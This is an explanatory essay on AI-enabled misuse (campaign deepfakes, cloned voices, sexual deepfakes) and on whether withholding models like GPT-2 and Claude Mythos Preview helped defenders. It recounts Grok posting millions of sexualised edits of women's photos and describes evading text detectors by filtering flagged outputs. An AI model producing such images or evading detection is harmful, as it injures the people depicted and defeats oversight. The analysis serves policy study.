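The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains how the group found campaign advertisements that used AI. Its staff followed news reports, searched for advertisements that disclosed their use of AI, and looked for suspicious pictures themselves. The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising. The group is sure that it missed some advertisements, since no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI use, and more than 70 per cent of the videos it had found by October carried no disclosure. Part of the rise during 2026 could come from searching harder, but the group's effort would have had to change enormously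 to explain the jump from 2024.

These sums measure what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, which is far more than the advertisements cost to make. They include videos in which AI only supplied a stock shot of a handshake. They do not measure how many deepfakes there were, let alone how many voters were deceived.

Some of the advertisements were deepfakes. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed a synthetic Talarico reading out posts that the real one had written years before. Reuters (2026) noted that he then seemed to add "So true", and that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. A later advertisement by his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon while giving an invented speech on God and gender. Texas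 bans political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. PolitiFact found that AI advertisements from one group, Citizens for Sanity, had already appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times by 22 June.

Few viewers would think the crayon is real, but that may not matter much. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that watching a public figure do something bad can leave a negative feeling even in people who know the video is synthetic. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that such ads might backfire on their sponsors because Americans distrust AI. The Wesleyan count can't be used to decide between these views because it records spending, not votes.

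In 2020, Tim Hwang ranked custom deepfakes above crude ones as a threat. He was partly right, since the Talarico videos were made to order. But he also expected the need to hide, the time it took to train a model and the shortage of data to hold sophisticated groups back. A party committee that puts its name on an advertisement is not trying to hide, and footage of a Senate candidate is readily available. Neither Wesleyan nor the press recorded which programs the campaigns used, so this evidence cannot show whether open weights or hosted services mattered more.

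People kept using older methods, such as edited clips and pictures taken out of context. The Texas Tribune (2026) described AI as a faster and more accessible addition to them.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a fake, which Hany Farid had warned of in 2018. This is the hardest political harm to count, because a politician who lies about a genuine recording leaves no synthetic media for researchers to find. Sarah Kreps, who had run the GPT-2 experiments, added that constant suspicion is tiring and that people may come to assume content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

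### Cloned voices

Fears of voice impersonation came true early. Thieves were already using imitation voices when Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote their guidance in July 2019. A voice is easier to fake than a video because it has no images that could look wrong.

In the best-known political case, in January 2024, thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a magician to make the recording with a commercial hosted service from ElevenLabs. The magician told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million. The recordings that the Russian operation released in Ecuador and Bolivia in 2026 were the same kind of deception, but were aimed at a crisis rather than an election.

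Fraud has probably done more damage. Early in 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance director, were deepfakes. That loss was exceptional. In a more ordinary case, a parent gets a call that seems to come from a child in trouble. Many of those victims never report it, and those who do seldom have a recording that anyone could test. Nobody therefore has a good count of this misuse, which "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" singled out in 2018 as perhaps needing restraint in publication.

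### Sexual images

Sexual deepfakes existed from the start, so nobody had to predict them. The relevant questions are how much they grew and what people used to make them.

The first widely quoted count came from Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In *The State of Deepfakes*, published in autumn 2019, the company reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the 7,964 it had found the previous December. Non-consensual pornography made up 96 per cent of the 2019 total. All the people whose faces had been used on the pornographic sites it examined were women.

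Deeptrace could count only the videos it found in public. Websites that specialise in deepfake pornography are easy to search, but fakes shared privately, such as those sent to a former girlfriend's employer or posted in a closed political chat group, are not. The 96 per cent figure therefore covers only videos that Deeptrace could find, and it leaves out still images such as those DeepNude produced in the summer of 2019. Even so, politics is very unlikely to have been the main use of deepfakes that year.

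The tools then changed. Open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which arrived in 2022, could draw almost anything from a written description, and users could teach them a particular face. They do this with a small add-on file, usually through a method called low-rank adaptation. The method leaves the model's original weights W alone and trains only a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

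Here B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. A million numbers are needed to fill W if it is 1,000 by 1,000, but if B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, they hold only 16,000 between them. The correction is therefore quick to train and its file is easy to share, and anyone who has the base model can add the face to it.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) identified almost 35,000 model files on public websites that imitated real people. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded the files just under 15 million times since November 2022. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful graphics card. Of more than 2,000 files they analysed in detail, 96 per cent imitated women. Some of the women were celebrities, and others were Instagram users with small followings.

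Hawkins and colleagues worked from the files' descriptions, tags and download counts, which show what was available and how popular it was, but not what people made with it. One user can download the same file several times or use it to make many pictures, and not everyone who downloads a file that reproduces an actress's likeness wants to make sexual images of her. The researchers found many files whose tags or descriptions pointed to sexual use, although the sites' terms seemed to forbid it. They thought they had probably found only a fraction of such files, since people also train them and keep them private.

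This is the clearest case of misuse carried out with open weights, and the sharing sites were almost the only place where anyone could still intervene.

Then a hosted service produced the largest burst of abuse on record. In the last days of December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X made it easy for users to alter any picture on the site with Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. Users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly.

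The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had made about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures that Grok had posted between 29 December and 8 January, worked out what share was sexualised, and scaled up:

$$4.6 \text{ million} \times 0.65 \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

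With a random sample of that size, chance alone would move the estimate by less than one percentage point either way, so the definition matters more. The group counted realistic pictures of people in sexual poses or revealing clothes, whether or not Grok had started from a photograph of a real person or that person minded. Three million is therefore not the number of victims or of non-consensual pictures. It also covers only what Grok posted on X, not what users made in private.

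The counts of 14,678 videos, 35,000 files and three million pictures don't form a trend because they measure different things, but the effort required fell from one to the next. In 2017 a user of face-swapping software had to find the pictures and spend days training a model. In 2025 he could download someone else's file. With Grok he typed a sentence under the woman's own post, where she was likely to see the result.

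Grok's users never held the weights of the model that made those pictures, so withholding weights protected nobody here. xAI had the control that defenders of API access value, but at first it chose not to use it. Under pressure, it limited the picture tool on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, and a few days later it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Apple had also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a report cited by Ding and colleagues.

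## Whether holding a model back gave defenders useful time

Withholding a model can reduce misuse by keeping it from abusers until somebody else publishes an equivalent, and by giving defenders time to prepare. The dates of GPT-2's replications show how long it was kept from abusers. The benefit to defenders is harder to judge, because it depends on what they built in that time and whether they would have built it anyway.

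### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked what determines whether publishing research makes its misuse more or less likely. They considered only security. Openness has other benefits, so research could be worth publishing even if publication makes misuse more likely.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should not justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same result, though they often do. If every laboratory used this argument, everything would be published, so each should ask what rule it wants the whole field to follow.

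To use published research, attackers also have to notice and understand it, and they may need money or skills that the paper does not supply. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Releasing code adds weaker programmers to this group, and releasing trained weights adds people who cannot afford to train the model. Attackers can sometimes learn from defensive research too, since the design of a detector shows how to avoid it.

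The same questions apply to defenders. They may already have the insight or know of the danger, and they may or may not be able to use the research. Shevlane and Dafoe added three more factors for defenders:

- how many people will look for a solution once the research is public
- whether a good solution exists, which depends on how deep the weakness goes, whether anyone can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence
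- how hard the solution is to spread, which is easiest when one organisation can impose it and users hardly have to do anything

Software flaws meet most of these conditions, which is why computer security favours disclosure. The case for disclosure is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

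Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was closer to the example of locks, where a weakness is hard to fix. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. A detector might catch the fake, but someone would have to monitor phone calls to use it. Telling people to trust less also does harm, because they start to doubt true information.

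Their questions give roughly these answers for an ordinary software flaw and for GPT-2:

| Question | Software flaw | GPT-2 in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because other people find the same flaws | Governments probably, most spammers and trolls probably not |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes working code | Easily with the weights, but from the paper alone only with skill and a lot of computing |
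| Does it tell defenders something new? | Usually, since each flaw is different | The warning did, and OpenAI gave that without the weights |
| Who will look for a solution? | The software's maker | University groups and large platforms |
| Is there a good one? | A patch, often within weeks | Detectors that catch some of the text |
| Can it spread? | Through automatic updates | Each website has to run a detector, and readers have to change their habits |

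Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI. They based this on a comparison of fields and did not measure any harm. But their argument does answer one criticism of OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2, told them that OpenAI's delay of several months was too long because software disclosures are often delayed by only about a month. A month is enough in computer security because a patch can be ready by then.

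### How long OpenAI had GPT-2 to itself

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released the full model on 5 November, 264 days later. By the end of May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had a model of the same size and design. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, described how they trained the largest version of Grover, their fake-news generator, for two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips, at $0.30 per core for each hour:

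$$256 \times \$0.30 \times 24 \times 14 \approx \$25{,}800$$

Collecting the news articles to train it on cost another $10,000.

Connor Leahy announced his own full-size copy of GPT-2 in June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) wrote that he had never used this kind of model or chip before, and that Google had lent him a more powerful machine than OpenAI's. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's largest release at that point. After deciding to keep the full-size weights private, he checked them with OpenAI's help and found serious mistakes in his earlier tests. On LAMBADA, which tests word prediction over long passages, his model had a perplexity of 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 (lower is better).

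In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy said he thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them. He still held the model back, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one, and partly because releasing it would undermine his argument for caution. His code was public, though, so he withheld only part of his work.

The first public equivalent came from Brown University. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues presented the work of two master's students with no experience of language modelling. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their post appeared within 11 days of OpenAI's release of its 774-million-parameter model on 20 August, since it mentions that model and Solaiman and colleagues date it to August. The students' model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most test datasets.

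| Date in 2019 | Model of about GPT-2's full size | Days since announcement | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---:|---|
| By 31 May | Grover | 106 at most | At first its makers, then researchers who applied |
| June | Leahy's copy | 107 to 136 | Nobody else |
| 20 to 31 August | OpenGPT-2 | 187 to 198 | Everyone |
| 11 September | CTRL, from Salesforce | 209 | Everyone |
| 17 September | Grover | 215 | Everyone |
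| 5 November | GPT-2 | 264 | Everyone |

The date for CTRL is the day Salesforce's researchers submitted their paper. Grover's public release date comes from a notice on the project's code page, *Grover* (2019).

The public could not download any model of GPT-2's full size for the first 187 to 198 days, or 71 to 75 per cent of the delay. For the remaining ten weeks or so, anyone could get one elsewhere while OpenAI withheld its own. If private copies are counted too, OpenAI was the only holder of such a model for at most 106 days, or 40 per cent of the delay. That period may have been shorter, because OpenAI did not say when the groups it had spoken to finished their replications.

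Grover could only partly substitute for GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues thought Grover wrote believable news more reliably, but that GPT-2's broader training might suit other kinds of misuse. But readers found the smaller model OpenAI released in August almost as credible as the full one, so most of what an abuser would have wanted was already public before the students released their copy.

The two student projects suggest different things about how hard GPT-2 was to copy. Gokaslan and Cohen, the Brown students, presented theirs as proof that many people could do it. Leahy had the hardware and a design nearly identical to OpenAI's, but his model was far worse. One difference is that Gokaslan and Cohen adapted Grover's code and kept most of its settings. Grover's team had published that code to help defenders, but it shortened the delay that was meant to give them time, much as Ovadya and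 Whittlestone's composition problem would predict.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to judging the delay by these dates, because the dates reflect what OpenAI's decision achieved when others did not follow it. If the Brown students and Salesforce had also waited, the public would not have had an equivalent model until 17 September at the earliest, and later if the Grover team had waited too.

### What defenders built

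In May, OpenAI published samples from all four models, which people could use to build detectors. It also released a simple detector based on how often particular words and pairs of words appeared. Guessing would have been correct 50 per cent of the time. The detector was correct 74 per cent of the time when the full model drew from all possible next words, and 93 per cent when the model drew only from the 40 most probable.

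OpenAI built the stronger November detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had published that summer. The detector was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the full GPT-2. The test used 5,000 passages of human writing from the web and 5,000 by GPT-2, all several hundred words long and none used in training.

OpenAI tested its detector under favourable conditions. Accuracy passed 90 per cent only at around 70 words, so short comments and social media posts would have been harder to detect. Accuracy also depended heavily on the settings used to generate the text. A version trained on text that drew each word from the 40 most probable scored 99 per cent on similar text, but 50 per cent, no better than guessing, on text that drew from the full vocabulary. OpenAI largely solved this by training the detector on text generated with more varied settings, which raised its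 accuracy to between 94 and 96 per cent across all the settings tested. An abuser could still make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its earlier detection approach fell to 76 per cent.

Even 95 per cent is too low for a website to rely on. Suppose that one article in 1,000 is machine-written and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. Out of a million articles it would catch 950 of the 1,000 fakes, but it would also flag 5 per cent of the 999,000 real ones:

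$$\frac{950}{950 + 49{,}950} \approx 1.9\%$$

About 98 of every 100 flagged articles would have been written by people. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, half the flags would be correct, and at 99.99 per cent, about nine in ten would be. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but OpenAI also thought a working system would need accuracy between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. In November the company advised combining its detector with human judgement and metadata, which is information about a message other than its content.

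Other groups also worked on detecting synthetic text that year. A tool called GLTR highlighted improbable words, which raised untrained readers' success at spotting synthetic text from 54 to 72 per cent. But according to Solaiman and colleagues, platforms already fought abuse largely through metadata, such as internet addresses, the timing of posts and the connections between accounts. This approach works whether a person or a program wrote the text, and it did not require delaying GPT-2.

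Detectors improved during this period. In the harder setting, accuracy at detecting the full model's text rose from 74 to 94 per cent between May and November. But OpenAI published the better detector on the same day as the full model, so other people could not install it beforehand, and abusers could immediately test their text against it. The samples from May gave defenders a more useful head start.

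### Whether defenders need the generator

Zellers and colleagues thought that withholding generators could make the public less safe, because the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself. They trained several detectors on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated articles and tested them on 8,000 others. The largest Grover was right 92 per cent of the time, and they reported 73 per cent accuracy for the best existing alternatives.

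Their explanation has to do with how a generator chooses words. To avoid nonsense, it usually draws only from the most probable words, whose probabilities add up to some share *p*, and never uses the rest. People do use improbable words now and then. If each word a person writes has the same independent chance *p* of falling among the probable ones, the chance that all *n* words do is

$$p^n$$

With *p* at 0.96 and 100 words, this is about 1.7 per cent. A long passage without a single improbable word is therefore suspicious, but a detector can identify one only if it ranks words much as the generator does.

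Rowan Zellers made the wider case for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought Grover was too hard to control to do much damage, and that a serious propagandist would have the money to train something larger. But defenders, he argued, needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors. He had given the largest model to more than 30 research teams after checking each applicant, but found this slow and disliked making up the rules himself.

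Part of Grover's advantage came from its size. The detector that scored 92 per cent had 1.5 billion parameters, while its rivals had at most 355 million. When the detectors were all about that smaller size, Grover scored 80 per cent on the largest Grover model's articles, GPT-2 scored 70 and BERT scored 68. OpenAI's work also suggests that the best detector need not be the model that wrote the text. RoBERTa does not generate text in the way GPT-2 does, yet it recognised GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 of similar size did. A detector like RoBERTa can be trained using only samples of GPT-2's writing, without access to the model itself.

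Defenders need samples that resemble what an abuser will produce, and only someone with access to the generator can make new ones with other settings or after fine-tuning. The Middlebury Institute found that Grover missed most text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on extremist writing. Grover almost never flagged human text by mistake, so even one or two flags among a hundred posts from the same network could justify suspicion. It is therefore useful for investigating a campaign, but it misses too much to filter individual posts.

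One Grover experiment gives some support to staged release. A detector trained on only 16 to 256 articles from the largest model did little better than chance. Adding thousands of articles from a medium-sized version raised its accuracy to about 78 per cent. Publishing a smaller model first may therefore help defenders prepare for the larger one. However, OpenAI found that detectors trained on text from small models were worse at detecting text from large models than detectors trained on text from large models.

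Release also helps people trying to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that when the Grover team discarded every article its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, at least until the detector had many of them to learn from. An abuser with the same detector can filter articles this way too. The sensible arrangement was to give defenders the generator first, as both OpenAI and the Grover team tried to do. Grover's restricted period was shorter than OpenAI's but more useful to researchers, because the Grover team had more than 30 partners and OpenAI had four.

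Recognising generated text from its style has become harder since then. OpenAI released another detector in January 2023, soon after launching ChatGPT, but withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that as generators improved, their text would eventually become statistically indistinguishable from human writing. The accuracy figures from 2019 are therefore a poor guide to how well detection works on the models of 2026. Defenders now rely heavily on developers to mark what their systems generate and monitor their customers, but neither measure is reliable against someone who runs an open-weight model privately.

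### Later intervals

After GPT-2, the time between a restricted model and a public equivalent ranged from days to, in the case of GPT-3, two years or more. For images it was a few months. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and admitted users gradually. DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list 138 days later, on 22 August, when Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a generator of roughly comparable quality.

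OpenAI's rules and filters for DALL-E 2 did not apply to people using Stable Diffusion, which some soon adapted to make likenesses of real women. The four and a half months between DALL-E 2's announcement and Stable Diffusion's public release could have protected those women only if platforms or lawmakers had used that time to prepare for models without filters.

Stability AI had also planned a staged release, starting with a hosted version. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked even sooner. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. By 3 March, someone had posted them on the forum 4chan for anyone to download.

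Nobody had to replicate LLaMA or spend anything on training, because its weights leaked. A leak becomes likelier as more people receive a copy. To take an invented figure, if each recipient independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the risk would be about 4 per cent with four recipients and 26 per cent with 30, and a leak would be almost certain with 500. It is therefore hard to share weights widely with defenders and still keep them secret, and letting defenders use a hosted copy is safer.

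Replication itself has become very cheap for old models. Willison (2026) quoted a programmer who needed about three hours and $73 to train a model that outscored GPT-2 on a set of standard tests, compared with $43,000 in 2019. For the newest models, the relevant figure is how long open-weight ones take to catch up. Recent estimates are these:

| Estimate | What it compares | How far open weights trail |
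|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, late 2025 | General capability index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The same index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Barry | Hacking and other cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 93 days |

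Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, produced the first estimate and updated it in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used about 110 results from 17 tests. The longer gap it found on private tests may be more reliable, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train on the answers. The hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a large spread even among leading open-weight models, with Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

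By these estimates, a developer that withholds a frontier model in 2026 can expect to gain three to ten months before people can download something similar. OpenAI had about six months with GPT-2. The developer may gain less time if someone steals the weights, and more if its model is unusually far ahead or if it gives defenders access before announcing the model.

### When a delay protects people

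Almost no misuse of GPT-2 was visible in 2019, and most of the misuse OpenAI had predicted came later, with better models, so the delay itself prevented very little. Any substantial benefit had to come from defences built during the delay. The size of that benefit depends on *d*, the share of harm those defences remove after an equivalent model appears.

A delay can make *d* large if defenders have the model, or good samples from it, while abusers do not, and if defenders can finish and distribute a fix before an equivalent model comes out. GPT-2 met the first condition only partly and the second hardly at all, because detectors were not accurate enough and people could not simply stop trusting text. Delay helps even less with fake sexual images, because detecting a fake does not undo the victim's humiliation.

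Holding a model back is more promising when defenders can use the time to repair software flaws, so Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, has a better case for doing so than OpenAI had. The repairs must still reach users in time, because a public repair can show an attacker where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox repairs that were public but not yet installed on users' computers into working attacks on six releases.

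People who disagree about a particular delay could settle much of it by measuring *d*. Before release, a developer would give early access to half of a group of willing platforms or software makers, chosen at random. When an equivalent model became public, testers would try the same set of harmless mock attacks on everyone. If 40 per cent of them succeeded against the organisations without early access and 30 per cent against those with it, then

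$$d = 1 - \frac{30}{40} = 25\%$$

The testers would also have to count false alarms, since a platform could stop every fake by blocking everyone. The two groups would have to keep their defences private until the test, or the result would understate the benefit.

Where nobody can arrange this, a developer could run the same attacks before and after the delay. For software, it could count how many computers were still vulnerable on the day an equivalent model came out. But a comparison over time attributes to the delay progress that would have happened anyway. That error could be large for GPT-2, because the detector that improved most during the delay was built on RoBERTa, which Facebook had developed for other purposes and published openly.

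## What later frontier-model releases took from 2019

Developers rarely repeated GPT-2's staged release, and most added safeguards to their models instead, as The Decoder observed. Parts of the 2019 approach survived, including trials with selected users, control over the weights and published accounts of risk. Sometimes a developer said it was applying what it had learned from GPT-2. In other cases the only evidence of influence is the similarity in practice, and a company that charges for its models also has commercial reasons to keep the weights private.

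### GPT-3 and staged access

The influence of 2019 is clearest with GPT-3. When OpenAI announced its API in June 2020, it had to explain why it would sell a stronger model than GPT-2, which it had worried about a year earlier. It said it could not easily prevent misuse of GPT-2 once the weights were public, but with an API it could choose its customers, approve their uses and widen access gradually. It gave two other reasons for using an API: sales would pay for research, and few organisations outside large companies could run a model of GPT-3's size.

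OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller models to larger ones, but it offered the largest GPT-3 model from the start and gradually expanded access to it. Developers joined a private trial, then needed OpenAI's approval before releasing a finished application to the public. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, 17 months after announcing the trial. As in 2019, it could pause between steps, but now it could also revoke access.

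The purpose of OpenAI's partnerships also changed. In 2019 it had shared the unreleased GPT-2 with research groups so they could study its dangers. In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which wanted the model for its products.

### Faces, voices and video

OpenAI had to deal with deepfakes in the strict sense when it released the image generator DALL-E 2. In April 2022, it asked the first users not to share realistic faces. In July, when it admitted many more people, it blocked uploads of realistic faces and attempts to make likenesses of public figures. In September, after improving its filters, it let users upload and edit faces again. Miles Brundage co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and also worked on the report about DALL-E 2's risks.

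The limit on faces protected the people depicted as well as viewers, which had not been necessary with GPT-2. But it applied only to OpenAI's service, and by September 2022 anyone could download Stable Diffusion. OpenAI loosened the rule again in March 2025, when it let ChatGPT's new image generator depict adult public figures unless they opted out.

Restricted previews of voice and video systems followed:

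| System | First shown | Who could use it at first | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | February 2024 | Safety testers and some artists | Open to subscribers from December 2024; OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice cloner | March 2024 | A small group of partners | No general release followed the preview; OpenAI later offered custom voices to approved customers |
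| VALL-E 2, Microsoft's voice cloner | June 2024 | Nobody outside Microsoft | Microsoft called it a research project and planned no public access |

Voice Engine could copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI's partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. OpenAI also used the preview to advise banks to stop identifying customers by voice, the kind of warning people had hoped a delayed release would allow. However, OpenAI was withholding an ability that abusers already had, as the fake Biden call had shown two months earlier. When OpenAI later offered custom voices, it required a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement, much like the check Lyrebird had used before 2019.

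OpenAI attributed its caution over Voice Engine to the risk of impersonation in an election year, and Microsoft gave similar reasons for VALL-E 2. Those reasons are enough to explain the caution, so the two cases resemble GPT-2's release but aren't evidence that it influenced them. Microsoft was less cautious with another voice model, VibeVoice, which it published with its weights in August 2025. It took the project down within weeks because people were using it in ways Microsoft had not intended, but copies were already circulating.

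In November 2024, some artists with early access to Sora, who objected to being used as unpaid testers, set up a web page that let anyone use the model. OpenAI stopped the leak within hours by shutting off access. It could do this because the artists only had a connection to its servers, whereas Meta could not retrieve LLaMA's weights after they leaked in 2023.

The effectiveness of access controls still depends on what their rules cover. OpenAI's Sora app of autumn 2025 required users to get a living person's permission before putting them in a video, but this rule did not cover people who had died. People made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI blocked his likeness that October after his estate complained.

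### From withholding to testing

By 2023, developers showed caution mainly by publishing system cards, which report a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI released one for GPT-4 that March, after about eight months of testing and adjusting the model with help from more than 50 outside experts. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 first and openly studied its risks afterwards, whereas the public did not know GPT-4 existed during those eight months. The delay therefore provoked no comparable argument about openness, but it also gave people outside the small group of testers no time to prepare.

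System cards owe something to both GPT-2's six-month report and "model cards", which are short standard descriptions of how a model performs and what it is for. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in a paper first posted in October 2018, before GPT-2's release in 2019, and OpenAI published one with the full GPT-2.

Outsiders learn more from a system card than they did from GPT-2's announcement, but the developer chooses the tests, decides what result would stop a release, and decides whether and when to publish the card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written frameworks that specify which capabilities call for which precautions, which OpenAI lacked in 2019, but each company sets its own rules and can revise them.

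### The argument over what GPT-2 had been for

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI said it used to imagine artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving at a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were so, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", and a laboratory would treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said this was how it had approached GPT-2.

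OpenAI came to expect a series of gradually more useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. But the company wrote that it might one day limit a model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, praised most of the post but objected to its history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He thought the post was setting up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

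OpenAI's February 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the main point. The company did not mention AGI and presented the problem as gradual. It wrote about people already abusing the internet with fake accounts and automated harassment, and about the falling cost of fake content. It expected performance to improve further with more data and computing power, and it described its worries as the "early beginnings" of concerns that might grow over time.

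OpenAI's later account is right that the 2019 decision was practice. At the time, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped it would serve as a case study, because the field would "eventually need to tackle" publication norms. It also quoted its charter, which is largely about AGI, and Jack Clark linked the exercise to AGI that August. But practising does not show that OpenAI expected a sudden jump, because people can also practise for danger that arrives gradually. Some staff may have privately expected a jump, though nothing in the announcement suggests that the decision depended on it.

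Brundage also overstated his case, because the February text contained no plan for the larger models. His description fits only from May onwards. By August, OpenAI expected staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, to become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

His complaint about the burden of proof is also hard to reconcile with his claim to have been completely consistent. In February 2019 OpenAI kept the full model private until it found reasons to publish. Under iterative deployment it normally releases a model and then looks for reasons to restrict it. Both methods involve steps and learning, but they differ in what happens when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, as was the case in 2019.

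Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could count on small changes, because a new system may differ greatly from the last. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks from AI, added that a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them. A year later, Anthropic reported a model that differed greatly from its predecessor, as Trager had said a new system might.

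### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that, because of the model's hacking ability, it did not plan to make it generally available. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers would have similar models before long.

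Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work only. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay, and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, whose volunteers could otherwise hardly afford to keep up. When it later expanded the project, Anthropic said it had mostly added partners for which it estimated that a serious attack could affect more than 100 million people.

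Three of the seven people who wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, Clark and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. The Glasswing announcement does not mention GPT-2, though, and its design is closer to coordinated disclosure in computer security. OpenAI had borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" in 2019, when there were no flaws to repair, whereas Glasswing dealt with thousands.

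No written rule required the decision either. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out precautions for dangerous models. So the most prominent refusal to release a model since GPT-2 was again a one-off judgement.

### The evidence for each warning

Anthropic offered much better evidence than OpenAI had:

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
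|---|---|---|
| Feared misuse | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam | Attacks on widely used software |
| Evidence published | Sample texts, scores on language tests, a product-review generator | Examples of repaired flaws, comparisons with an earlier model, a system card of 244 pages |
| Outsiders' part beforehand | Some commented on drafts, and journalists tried the model | Partners used the model for weeks, and governments and other groups tested it |
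| What defenders could do | Discuss the risk and work on detectors | Find flaws and repair them |

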